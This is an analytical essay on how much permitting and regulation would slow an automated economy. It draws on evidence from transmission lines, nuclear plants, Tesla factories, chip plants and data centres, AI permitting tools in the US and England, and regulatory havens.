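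A transmission line's length explains only part of its review time. Each extra 100 miles was associated with about five more months of review, but the correlation was moderate (0.41). The longest review the paper reports took 11.1 years, for a 290-mile line between Oregon and Idaho. The true maximum may be higher, because the paper lists the SunZia line in New Mexico and Arizona at 7.6 years, but its own dates run 14 years, from a first notice in May 2009 to a last decision in May 2023. The 7.6-year figure may leave out a gap between two reviews.

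Most of the finished lines entered service two to four years after the last federal decision, so approval and construction took similar amounts of time. Robots could make construction much faster, since it consists of building the same tower hundreds of times.

Federal review is only part of the approval time. The Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low cost reliable and abundant energy* (2026) cites an Energy Department study of more than 30 transmission lines whose development began after 2005. The lines took around ten years on average to get all their permits. If both figures are roughly right, more than half of that time was spent outside the federal environmental review, on early planning, talks with landowners and state proceedings.

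The Energy Department has since set a two-year target for federal reviews of major lines. The Niskanen Center calculated that 15 of the 33 lines would have qualified outright, and that the target would have shortened their reviews by a total of 37 years, or about two and a half years each. The lines might not have opened that much sooner, because a developer who gets federal approval two years early could still spend those two years waiting for a state commission.

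Approval took less time than construction in the most recent American nuclear project, even though nuclear power looks like the clearest case of regulation holding back an industry. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in 2008 and got it in 2012. Construction began in earnest in 2013, and the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. China began building the fifth reactor at its Fuqing plant in 2015 and was running it commercially by early 2021, a little over half the time construction took at Vogtle.

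A fairer comparison is Sanmen in eastern China, which has the same reactor design as Vogtle and whose first unit took more than nine years to build, from 2009 to 2018. This suggests that much of the delay at Vogtle came from building an unfamiliar design, a problem that experienced robot crews could eventually solve. Safety rules can also slow construction, for example when an inspector orders a crew to redo a weld, and the dates don't distinguish those delays from ones caused by ordinary mistakes. There are too few reactors to tell how much of the difference between the two countries comes from regulation.

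### Overlapping delays

Adding up approval times would exaggerate how much time reform could save today. Developers design the project, look for money and negotiate with suppliers while their applications are pending, and they often have several applications in progress at once. When waits overlap, removing the longest saves only the difference between it and the next longest.

Because of the same overlap, today's timelines understate how much red tape would matter once machines did the rest of the work. Suppose designing and financing a mine takes 24 months, getting a permit takes 30 months over the same period, and building the mine then takes 28 months. The times with machines are invented to illustrate the effect.

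| Months | Today | With machines |
|---|---|---|
| Design and finance | 24 | 3 |
| Permit, over the same period | 30 | 30 |
| Building | 28 | 9 |
| Total with the permit | 58 | 39 |
| Total without the permit | 52 | 12 |

Today, abolishing the permit would save six months out of 58, so a mining company could fairly call red tape a minor nuisance. With machines doing the work, abolishing it would save 27 months out of 39, even though the permit would take no longer than it does today.

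The example assumes that the permit office works at the same speed in both cases, but it may not. The office probably spends part of its 30 months waiting for the applicant's surveys and revised designs, which machines could deliver almost at once. That would leave the time it takes for officials to deliberate, neighbours to object and courts to hear appeals.

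## How much of the time to build a factory or data centre is red tape

Unlike mines, factories and data centres can go almost anywhere, and firms sometimes build much the same plant under two different sets of rules. Comparing such plants is a better test of red tape than a single country's average. In the cases with usable dates, about a third of the total time passes before construction starts, in both quick and slow places. Some of that time is spent on design and buying land, so the share due to red tape is smaller.

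### Tesla in Shanghai and near Berlin

Binder's example of fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which he says took 168 days. The number comes from Chinese state media, and Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* reports it as 168 working days from the permits to the electricity connection. That is nearly eight months at five working days a week. The article says about six months, which would require crews to work six or seven days a week. The correction has little effect on Binder's model, because his summary already allows about a year for a building.

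Tesla's Shanghai factory took about 18 months from agreement to operation, six of them before construction. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, got the land in October and broke ground on 7 January 2019, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). Teslarati reported that a construction permit took effect nine days before the groundbreaking ceremony. Trial production had begun by late October 2019, and the factory went into operation in January 2020.

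Tesla's second Shanghai plant, which makes large batteries, followed a similar pattern. Tesla began using a simplified approvals service in December 2023 and had its construction permit by May 2024 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead*, 2024). Construction then took nine months (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production*, 2025), so approvals took about five of the 14 months even with the simplified service.

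The German factory took longer. Brandenburg's State Chancellery (2022), in *Landesumweltamt erteilt Genehmigungsbescheid für Tesla-Autofabrik*, counts 843 days, or about 28 months, between Tesla's announcement in November 2019 and the final permit in March 2022. The formal procedure took 26 of those months. Brandenburg's environment ministry (2022), in *Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg erteilt Genehmigung für Tesla-Fabrik in Grünheide (Mark)*, says the paperwork filled more than 23,700 pages. Officials had to consider 813 objections and comments from 15 public bodies, and they attached more than 400 conditions to the permit.

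Tesla caused some of this delay. It changed its plans several times and added a battery factory after the procedure began, so officials had to repeat part of the public consultation. They received the last documents in December 2021 and issued the permit less than three months later.

Tesla started building at its own risk in spring 2020, under the first of 19 provisional approvals, and had largely finished both factories by the time the permit arrived. It had also tested the machinery by making up to 2,000 car bodies. Two conservation groups tried to stop some of these tests in June 2021, but the regional administrative court rejected their urgent application within the month (Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder), 2021).

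The delay that matters is the time the nearly finished factory stood waiting for its permit. Tesla told the regulator that it couldn't have begun regular production at the start of March 2022 anyway, because its cars didn't yet meet its quality standards. The company had a reason to say so, since it was trying to show that it hadn't begun production illegally. But if the statement is true, the permit procedure delayed the opening by only weeks, even though it lasted more than two years.

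Construction itself took about two years near Berlin and one in Shanghai. Getting permission in 19 instalments may have slowed the builders near Berlin, but so may the pandemic, and the German permit also covered a battery factory and an aluminium foundry. The dates alone don't show how much each factor contributed to the difference.

Building at risk saved Tesla a great deal of time. If it had waited for the final permit and then built for two years, the project would have taken more than four years from the start of the permit procedure. Robots would save much less time this way. If they could build the factory in six months, starting early would shorten a 32-month project by only six months, and starting more than six months before the final permit would leave the finished factory idle.

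### Chip plants

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, provides the main international data on chip plants. It covers about 635 new plants built between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, and was 736 in the Americas.

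The average time to build a plant in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's average was 642 and China's was 675. VerWey blames permitting for part of the difference, but his data can't show this. He counts from the start of construction, so waiting for initial permission can't explain any of the nine-month gap between the United States and Taiwan. Rules could still slow the work once it has started, for example by limiting night shifts. Lack of practice could also slow it, since the United States built only 22 new plants in the 2010s, compared with 95 in China.

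Exyte, which builds chip plants, has published estimates that include the earlier stages. Tom's Hardware reproduces them in *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

| Region | Months before construction | Months of construction | Total | Share before construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 | 37% |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 | 29% |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 | 30% |
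| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 | 32% |

The months before construction include design as well as permits, so counting them all as red tape overstates how long red tape takes. Some of the paperwork also continues after construction begins. In the United States, permits and design take 14 to 20 months, and builders start about 14 months in.

An American plant takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one, and 11 of those months come after building has begun. Tom's Hardware attributes the gap to slow permits and to Taiwanese crews working around the clock. According to Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz, the Exyte executive who presented the figures, mainly credited Taiwan's experience and its suppliers. He said that Taiwanese builders can work from drawings with half the usual detail because "they do it every day". Robots could match both the experience and the night shifts, which would leave the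 months before construction as a much larger share of the total.

Air-pollution permits are probably the biggest regulatory delay for an American chip plant. VerWey and *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, both cite a 2017 White House report that found permitting large projects could take 12 to 18 months. VerWey also feared that federal subsidies would trigger environmental reviews averaging four and a half years, but Congress later exempted some plants.

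A chip plant may need further permission after it opens, because its owner keeps replacing machines. Intel avoided this in Oregon with a permit that capped the plant's total emissions. Under the cap, Intel made 150 to 200 changes without applying for each one, and VerWey reports that this saved hundreds of working days. An economy whose technology improved quickly would need many more such changes, so a rule requiring a new application for each could matter more than the original permit.

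### How fast data centres go up

Data centres are probably the closest thing today to the rapid building that Binder describes. The research institute Epoch AI tracks the largest ones using satellite images and permit records. Most of its estimates of build time start at land clearing, so they leave out any earlier wait for permission.

| Source | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* | OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | About two years |
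| Epoch AI's *AI data centers* | The largest sites, from empty land to operation | Under two years |
| GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) | Epoch AI's range, from construction to operation | Just over one year to 3.6 years |
| Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) | A typical data centre | 12 to 18 months |
| Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) | A data centre for training the most advanced AI | 18 to 24 months |

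SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects due to open in 2025 and finds that the typical build took five months less than before. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, says location no longer affects speed much because developers use standard designs everywhere. This is some evidence that local rules don't slow construction much once it starts. It is little evidence about permits, because a project that never got one wouldn't have cleared any land for SynMax to observe.

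Epoch AI also finds that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Developers have managed this under existing rules, and Binder's automated economy would double at about the same rate. But one data centre can rely on existing power stations and factories, whereas an economy that doubled every ten months would have to double those too.

### xAI's first site in Memphis

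The best-known example of a fast project is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. xAI says it finished the project in 122 days after being told it would take 24 months. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, notes that xAI put the data centre in a former Electrolux factory. The 122 days therefore cover fitting out an existing building.

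Arranging power was harder than arranging the building. Large data centres often burn gas on site because they can get turbines running before the grid can supply power. Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed its turbines in Memphis before it had permits for them. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, eleven months after the data centre opened. Officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't need a permit in its first year. Environmental lawyers disputed this and said aerial photographs showed as many as 35 turbines.

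xAI expanded despite the dispute over the turbines. Its next data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Tennessee, and Epoch AI describes it as the largest in the world.

If xAI had needed an air permit before it could run any turbines at Colossus, and the permit had taken the 12 to 18 months that some large chip plants have needed, the wait would have been three to four and a half times as long as the work on the building. Colossus is good evidence that a determined firm can build very quickly, but much weaker evidence that permits hardly matter, because xAI saved much of its time by not waiting for one.

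Air pollution rules also affect which equipment developers choose. The Clean Air Act imposes major permitting requirements on sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI calculates that diesel generators for a gigawatt-scale data centre could reach that threshold within hours, so developers mostly keep diesel for emergencies and use gas for regular power.

### Why data centres are late

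The research firm Sightline Climate predicted in February 2026 that between 30 and 50% of the large data centres due that year would be late. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) attributes the delays to limited power, equipment shortages and local opposition. A quarter of the 140 projects due in 2026 hadn't disclosed where their electricity would come from. In 2025, 26% of 110 projects were delayed.

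SemiAnalysis, which sells competing data, disputes the prediction and argues that Sightline used a badly wrong figure for the total amount under construction. Many of the "late" projects may also never have been serious. SynMax found that developers of nearly 600 American projects, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, had at some point announced an opening in 2026. It now expects about 200 of them, totalling about ten gigawatts, to open.

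None of these sources gives the number of months each cause adds, so nobody can yet calculate what share of the delays comes from permits. But the causes can be sorted by whether machines would remove them.

| Cause | Evidence | Would full automation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and circuit breakers | American makers take about three years to deliver (Anthropic) | Yes, because robots could build more factories |
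| Skilled labour | Too few electricians and other technical workers (Anthropic) | Yes |
| Grid connection | Typically four to six years for a power station (Anthropic) | Partly; robots could build the upgrades, but the operator still has to agree |
| Permits | Federal, state and local approvals, most of them before construction | Only with the paperwork |
| Local opposition | 20 projects delayed or cancelled within a few months (S&P Global) | No |

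The count of 20 projects comes from S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026). The opposition is bipartisan. Fortune (2026) reports that Democrats tend to object to the environmental effects, while Republicans complain about secrecy, property values and electricity bills. At least one town with a data centre planned for OpenAI has banned further ones, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

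The causes of delay can also be hard to separate. SemiAnalysis says that one site built for Oracle has slipped to 2029 because it lacks a gas pipeline and faces burdensome regulation as a result. A survey could reasonably count that delay under either power or permits.

Anthropic emphasises permits more than the other sources do. It makes AI models and wants the government to approve data centres faster, so it has an interest in the answer. Its main point is that developers in the United States generally need every approval except the grid connection before they can start building. This means they can't overlap approval and construction as Tesla did in Germany. Anthropic gives three to six months as the typical time for construction permits in China, though its source warns that complex projects in big cities can take longer.

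### What permitting costs in money

Approvals cost money as well as time. The economists Evan Soltas and Jonathan Gruber studied land sales in Los Angeles for *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* and found that developers pay about 50% more for a site that already has its approvals. That premium covers the fees, the wait and the risk of refusal together. But land is only part of the cost of a building, so the premium adds much less than 50% to the cost of a finished home, and it would add an even smaller percentage to the cost of a factory full of expensive machines.

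Most of the cost of a chip plant is equipment, which costs about the same in the United States and Taiwan. Exyte says that construction costs about twice as much in the United States, because of higher wages and weaker supply chains as well as regulation. But the building accounts for only $4–6 billion of a plant that costs $20 billion or more. A $20 billion American plant would therefore cost $2–3 billion more than the same plant in Taiwan, a difference of 11 to 18%. In Binder's model, an increase of that size would barely affect growth, even if regulation caused all of it.

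Leaving a finished plant idle for a year would cost far more. In an economy growing at 0.79 a year, $20 billion invested elsewhere would become about $44 billion in that time.

Land-use rules may also make builders less productive. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) show that homes built per American construction worker rose quickly after the Second World War and fell after 1970, as local land-use rules were becoming stricter. They argue that these rules keep projects small, which keeps building firms small and gives them little reason to invest in better methods. Places with stricter rules do have smaller and less productive building firms, though other differences between those places could explain some of the pattern.

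If this is right, approval times understate the effect of regulation, because regulation also slows construction. That might help explain why the United States is slower than Taiwan both before and after work starts on a chip plant. The slowdown in construction matters less for an automated economy, because robots could share what they learned on one small site with every other robot. Builders would still lose the savings from building a thousand identical structures side by side.

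### A range for the total

The months before construction made up 33% of the total time for Tesla's Shanghai car factory, about 36% for its battery factory there, and 29 to 37% for chip plants. These are upper limits on the share due to approvals, because design, finance and land purchases take up some of those months. A reasonable estimate is that approvals account for between a tenth and a third of the total time for a factory.

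The range is wider for data centres. If permits take three to six months, as Anthropic says they do in China, and construction takes 18 to 24 months, permits take up 11 to 25% of the total time. If a site needs an air permit that takes 12 to 18 months before work can start, the share is 33 to 50%. Neither range includes the wait for a grid connection, which can be longer than everything else combined.

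Robots would increase these shares by speeding up construction, even if no rules were added. If construction took three to six months, as Binder thinks possible, and approvals still took six to twelve, approvals would account for 50–80% of the total. The effect on growth could still be small. If firms had spent only 5% of a project's cost before a one-year wait, the wait would add less than a month to the ten-and-a-half-month doubling time calculated earlier. This assumes the authorities can handle every application.

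The fastest projects are poor evidence on that point, because governments gave them special help. Liao (2018) reported in *Tesla Buys Discounted Land for Shanghai Gigafactory* that Tesla paid less than half the average price of industrial land in Shanghai. The company also borrowed from state-owned banks and became the first foreign carmaker to own its Chinese factory outright. A Morningstar analyst told Bloomberg Businessweek that he was surprised by how quickly officials approved the plant, and took the speed as a sign of support from Beijing.

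Even the German factory had unusual help. Ten days after Tesla announced it, Brandenburg set up a task force led by the state's premier, and the task force had met 26 times by the day the factory got its permit. A state can do that for one factory, but if its industry were doubling every year, it would soon have hundreds of projects that size, and the premier couldn't give each one that much attention.

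## Whether AI can speed up the approvals themselves

Most of the work behind a permit is reading, checking and writing, which machines in a fully automated economy could do. How much faster that would make approvals depends on how much of the delay comes from waiting periods set by law and from decisions that only certain people have the authority to make.

### What an approval consists of

An American environmental impact statement for a new power station, for example, involves roughly seven steps.

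| Step | What it consists of | What machines could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Work on designs, maps and forms | Nearly all of it |
| Completeness check | Work, comparing the file with a checklist | Nearly all of it |
| Technical studies | Work, plus waits for seasons and measurements | The analysis, but not the nesting season |
| Consultation | Work by other agencies, some with authority to object | The reading and replies, but not the agreement |
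| Public comment | A fixed wait, then work to sort and answer comments | Only the sorting and answering |
| Decision | An exercise of authority, after a fixed wait of at least 30 days | Only the supporting paperwork |
| Appeal | An exercise of authority by a court, with work on both sides | The research and drafting, but not the ruling |

Applicants often repeat the early steps because officials send back designs that break a rule. Software that finds the mistake before submission avoids a round of review, which may save more time than reading each file faster.

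If work made up three quarters of a 26-month review and AI did it instantly, the waiting and decisions would still take six and a half months.

### American permitting tools

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is building PermitAI, a set of AI tools for federal environmental reviews, with funding from the Department of Energy. More than 700 people have tested it. The laboratory's slide presentation, *PermitAI*, reports that the tools make research into past reviews about 50% more efficient and cut the time to sort public comments by an average of 94%. These are the developer's own figures, and they measure staff time on individual tasks, not how long a permit takes.

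The gain in drafting is much smaller. *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues) tested three AI agents on 102 sections of published impact statements. The agents, which could search documents and revise their drafts, took an average of 8 to 14 minutes per section. AI judges gave the best agent 3.75 out of 5 overall but only 3.47 for accuracy, on a scale where 3 means partly correct and 4 mostly correct. Human specialists gave it 4.1 on a sample of 25 tasks, but they saw only the draft that the AI judges had rated highest for each task.

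OpenAI (2026), which worked on the test with the laboratory, reports that the specialists thought such agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. That is surprisingly little for text that takes minutes to produce, probably because a specialist still has to check every fact. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the test was easier than real work, because the agents received detailed instructions and an average of six source documents, and the surveys were already done.

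If drafting takes up a third of a 26-month review, a 15% saving in drafting time shortens the review by about six weeks. OpenAI, which sells the models, forecasts a much larger reduction, with average approval times for federally reviewed projects falling "from months to weeks". But it acknowledges that the test leaves out the ambiguity and discretion of real permitting decisions.

The evidence on nuclear licensing is even narrower. Six of the 102 sections came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the laboratory has also tried its comment-sorting tool on material from the commission. Both uses concern environmental reviews, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could shorten a reactor's safety review, where a factual error could do far more harm.

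Los Angeles is trying out automated checks on plans for homes destroyed in the 2025 wildfires. Owners upload their drawings, and software from the Sydney firm Archistar reports which zoning and building rules the design breaks. In a presentation included in LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), Archistar claims that its software can cut a 12-month wait to less than two months, or eliminate it where a city lets the software approve plans by itself.

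The Los Angeles pilot is more modest. County staff still review the plans, and the software can't yet check structural calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. The Los Angeles Mayor's Office made the city's test version voluntary and kept the existing plan check. Archistar warned early users that results could take up to ten business days while it refined the system.

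A customer quoted in Archistar's *AI Plan Review Platform* says the time from submitting a plan to clearing it fell by 54%. That figure covers the whole wait, but it comes from a sales page, and a company has an incentive to quote its most satisfied customers.

### Planning tools in England

England has gone further with routine applications, such as loft conversions and extensions. Google DeepMind and the British firm Faculty have built PlanAssist for the government. According to OKDiario's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, the tool checks that an application is complete, compares it with planning policies and tree protections, looks for neighbours' objections, and drafts a report for a planning officer to edit.

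In *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (2026), written for Google DeepMind, Larter and Thacker say the tool cut the time officers spend assessing these applications by up to 58%. The trials took place in three councils, and 12 more are joining for a year of tests on live cases. The government wants to halve the average wait from eight weeks to four, according to its press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), but this saving in officers' time doesn't show that it will reach that target. Faster assessment could shorten the wait a great deal if applications spend most of the eight weeks in a queue, but it would hardly help if they spend that time waiting for neighbours to respond.

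The saving could also free officers for larger projects. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a blog post from the housing ministry, says householder and similar applications make up about 70% of an officer's workload. If PlanAssist saved 58% of all that work, officers would have more than twice as much time for everything else. This estimate is optimistic because 58% is the top of the range and assessment is only part of the work. Even with that much extra time, factory applications doubling every ten and a half months would use it up in about 13 months.

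Another government tool, Extract, turns old planning records and maps into digital data. In trials it took three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand, according to Inside Housing's *Government will roll out new Google-powered AI tool*. The government estimates that officers spend 250,000 hours a year checking such documents. England has 350,000 planning applications a year, so even eliminating the task would save an average of only 43 minutes of work per application.

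The largest measured time saving comes from summarising public consultations. MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) reports that a tool called PlanAI took 16 minutes to summarise three consultations in the Cambridge area, a job that had taken 18.5 hours by hand. Five more authorities then tested it on their own consultations, and the University of Liverpool, which developed the tool, says it worked well in all of them. The tool did not shorten the time that consultations stayed open.

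### AI that writes objections

Opponents of building can use the same technology. A British service called Objector searches planning applications for grounds to object and ranks them as high, medium or low impact. Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the NIMBY equilibrium?* (2025), quoting the Guardian, says it also writes letters and speeches and makes videos to "influence councillors". (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard".) The service costs £45, according to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism*. The founders say they want to "level the playing field", and they have a point, since a developer can afford planning consultants and most neighbours can't.

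English councils already report growing numbers of AI-generated comments on planning applications, according to the Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*. Some are far too long or cite policies and court cases that don't exist. The service has therefore written instructions telling AI systems to keep comments on an application to 800–1,000 words and never to invent case law.

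In the most extreme case, according to Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, one resident sent more than 500 emails, all apparently written by AI, about a single housing application in the Midlands. The emails included a 160-page critique, full of errors, of the developer's 35-page transport statement. This account comes from a commentator, and nobody seems to have checked it independently.

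People can also use AI to invent objectors. Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* reports that the head of a property company pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the London nightclub Heaven from made-up neighbours. He received a conditional discharge and had to pay little more than £100, which is unlikely to deter a company with a valuable site at stake.

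These cases show that the burden is real, but not how many weeks it adds to a decision. Officials have tools too. PermitAI's comment sorter handles more than 2,500 comments an hour, fast enough to sort 500 emails in 12 minutes. Answering them is harder, because one may contain a valid point that the council would be wrong to ignore. Machines could eventually do most of the answering too, by checking each claim against the plans and the law.

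Hearings would be harder to speed up. If a committee gives each objector three minutes, 500 objectors need 25 hours, however quickly AI wrote their speeches. The committee could limit the number of speakers, but that would give people less of a say.

Easier drafting could have a similar effect on the courts. A weak lawsuit over an American environmental review can already be worth filing just for the delay of about 18 months. If AI made such cases easier to prepare and the number of judges stayed the same, the wait for a ruling would grow. Councils are already receiving the letters, but the effect on courts is still a prediction. Judges could also use AI for research and dismiss hopeless cases sooner, so the net effect is uncertain.

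### Whether people would keep the final decision

Some people expect officials to delegate decisions once machines review applications better and faster than they do. A human check would then add delay and perhaps mistakes. The UK government seems inclined to delegate simple cases. In its contract notice for the planning tool, it asked for "instant decisions for straightforward applications", according to Dezeen, and listed "planning balance", the weighing of a scheme's benefits against its harms, among the processes to automate. Google DeepMind says officers approved more than 70% of PlanAssist's reports without changes. Either the reports were good or the officers didn't check them closely, and in both cases human approval could become a formality.

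The housing ministry (MHCLG), however, says publicly that planning officers will still weigh competing considerations and that a person will always take part in the decision. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, calls human control a "golden rule".

People may want to keep that rule for two different reasons. One is that machines make mistakes. Acharya gives this kind of reason when he says in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) that the drafting systems "still require human oversight". Better models could remove that need.

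The other reason is consent. When a council approves a factory, it accepts noise and traffic on behalf of people who can vote it out. A machine might predict the noise more accurately and weigh it more consistently, but nobody elected it. On this view, scrutiny should rise with the scale of change. Residents who would let software approve a loft conversion might insist on a vote about a robot factory that plans to double in size every year.

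The argument from consent is strong where the law requires somebody to weigh benefits against harms, but much weaker where it sets a fixed rule. In Los Angeles, for example, one test for a like-for-like rebuild is whether the new house is at most 10% taller than the old one. When elected officials set that limit, they decided what height is acceptable, and a machine can measure the height.

Governments can speed up approvals by turning judgements into rules or by giving authority to someone who can decide faster. In England, planning officers began deciding simple cases without waiting for a committee on 31 October 2026, a change that needed new regulations but no AI. Anthropic sells AI, but its proposals for faster permits also rely mainly on legal powers. It proposes a single federal review of the general effects of data centres, which agencies could reuse for each site, and building on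 federal land, where state and local zoning doesn't apply. China's national government limits how many days cities can take to process construction permits.

Requiring a human signature need not slow growth much if signing is quick. An officer who spent ten minutes on each report could sign about 10,000 a year, so 35 officers could handle all of England's planning applications. If applications doubled every year for five years, about 1,100 officers could still keep up. But if each decision took a full day of reading and discussion, handling that many would take about 50,000 officers. Human approval becomes a serious bottleneck only if officers deliberate over each decision, but that deliberation is also the reason to have a person decide.

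### Which red tape AI could remove

AI could remove much of the cost of applying for an approval, since consultants and lawyers mostly sell mental work. Applicants would still have to pay to meet the approval's conditions, such as fitting filters to a chimney.

AI could shorten approval delays, though not to zero. If it cut the wait for a permit from 30 months to 12, and firms spent 5% of a project's cost before the wait, the same calculation as before shows the economy's doubling time falling only from 12.7 months to 11.1.

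AI could help most with caps on approvals. If an office approves few projects because it has few staff, AI reviewers could be added as fast as new factories, so approval capacity could keep pace with the economy. But they couldn't lift a quota that a government had deliberately set, or create more time for public hearings and judges.

AI could prevent some refusals by correcting designs that break the rules and finding sites where fewer people would object, but it couldn't overcome a refusal from a council that doesn't want the project. If residents object to a mine's dust and lorries, a better-written application gives them no reason to change their minds, and they could use AI themselves to help the council write a refusal that survives an appeal.

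## Whether competition and emergencies would loosen the rules

Binder expects rapid growth even if some councils refuse a mine or a robot factory, because he thinks other places will accept them and grow rich. If one American state uses regulation to keep the robots out, he argues, the factories will be built in a neighboring state. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. If both held back, they would still have to stop every other country from buying or developing the machines, and Binder concludes that at least one would accept them.

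The independent researcher Carl Shulman makes a similar argument in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He accepts that rich countries restrict building, which has pushed house prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But he expects governments to relax their rules as the reward for doing so rises. The United Arab Emirates built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by making it easy to do business there. Shulman thinks the country would become a "regulatory haven" if it could multiply its income a hundredfold by permitting robot factories, and that stricter countries would loosen their rules once they saw the results.

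### How quickly a small region could overtake the rest

Suppose a region produces 1% of the world's output and doubles it every year, while the rest of the world stands still. The rest starts out 99 times as large, so the region overtakes it after 6.6 years, once the region's output has grown 99-fold. If the rest of the world grew at 3% a year, overtaking it would take about four months longer.

| Region's starting share of world output | Doubles every year | Doubles every two years | Slow start, then doubles every year |
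|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 years | 6.3 years | 7.2 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 13 years | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 20 years | 14 years |

The last column uses Binder's estimate for electricity, in which the first doubling takes four years and the second takes two. A slow start adds more time than an economy one-tenth the size does.

The rest of the world would respond before six years had passed, though. After four years the region would already have 14% of world output, and other governments would have had time to copy it or interfere. Large countries could also wait a while without being overtaken. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it loosened its rules two years after the region did and then grew just as fast, the region's economy would remain about a sixth the size of the US economy.

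Rivals of similar size have much less time to respond to each other. Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and he expects that to translate into weapons. China already manufactures more than the United States. A Chinese decision to go ahead would therefore put heavy pressure on Washington almost at once, whereas a small haven would put little on it in the first few years.

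### What a haven would need

A willing government would also need advanced AI chips. The Emirates, Shulman's example, can't make them and needs American permission to import them. Washington and Abu Dhabi announced a huge AI campus in May 2025, but it took until November for the US Commerce Department to let the Emirati firm G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Making chips at home would be harder still, because only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced ones, and the Dutch government controls exports of those machines.

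A haven also needs access to the AI itself. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (80000_Hours, 2026), Leicht argues that most countries without their own leading models will get the risks of AI and few of the benefits. Governments can cut off access to models as well as chips. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release.

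The Emirates also have too little land to match the rest of the world on solar power at home. Binder's solar figures imply that 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present energy use, would take up about 450,000 square kilometres, about five times the country's area. The Emirates could use nuclear power or build offshore, but Saudi Arabia or Australia would have a much easier time.

Finally, other countries would have to tolerate the haven. Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a bloc might see a rival's sudden boom as almost a hostile act, and Shulman agreed that this fear is one of the biggest obstacles to negotiating over advanced AI. A small state with a booming robot industry would probably need a powerful protector, which could insist on limits.

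These requirements leave far fewer candidates than Binder's "every other country". The United States and China could go ahead largely on their own, and perhaps a few large groups of countries could too. Most other places would need the consent of one of them.

Competition could also shrink the windfall that is supposed to persuade governments to loosen the rules. Dorrell notes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024, and that capital can move to avoid high taxes. If several havens bid for the same robot factories by cutting taxes, the owners would keep most of the gain, and residents would have less reason to put up with the noise.

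### Industries that moved when a government refused

Bitcoin mining is a good test of Binder's claim, because miners need only computers and cheap electricity. China hosted around half of the world's mining when it banned the industry in 2021. The computing power devoted to mining worldwide fell by more than half within weeks but recovered by about the end of the year. Some miners carried on secretly in China, and many others shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States, which soon became the largest host. Kazakhstan then ran short of electricity and cut miners off in early 2022.

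Data centres are hard to move once built, but developers can build the next one elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used so much land and power, and resumed on a small scale in 2022. Meanwhile the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait, went from having almost none to being one of the busiest places in Asia to build them. Johor soon became more selective too, and by late 2024 a state committee had turned down nearly 30% of applications, largely over water and power.

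In both cases the build-out moved to a neighboring host, as Binder predicts, and most delays were short. But the industry was easy to relocate and small compared with the economies that took it in. Within a few years, both new hosts also began refusing some projects. An economy doubling every year would meet such refusals in its new location much sooner.

### Emergency waivers

Governments have also loosened their rules when they felt threatened. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, equivalent to doubling every year. Shipyards took around eight months to deliver the first Liberty cargo ship in 1941, but averaged about six weeks per ship by 1943.

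During World War II, Congress let the government sign contracts without competitive bids and take possession of land before a court set the price. The Justice Department also put off antitrust cases that might have interfered with war production. But there was much less red tape to waive then, since the main federal environmental laws came decades later. The government also added restrictions, such as bans on making civilian cars and on most non-essential construction, to free steel and workers for the war.

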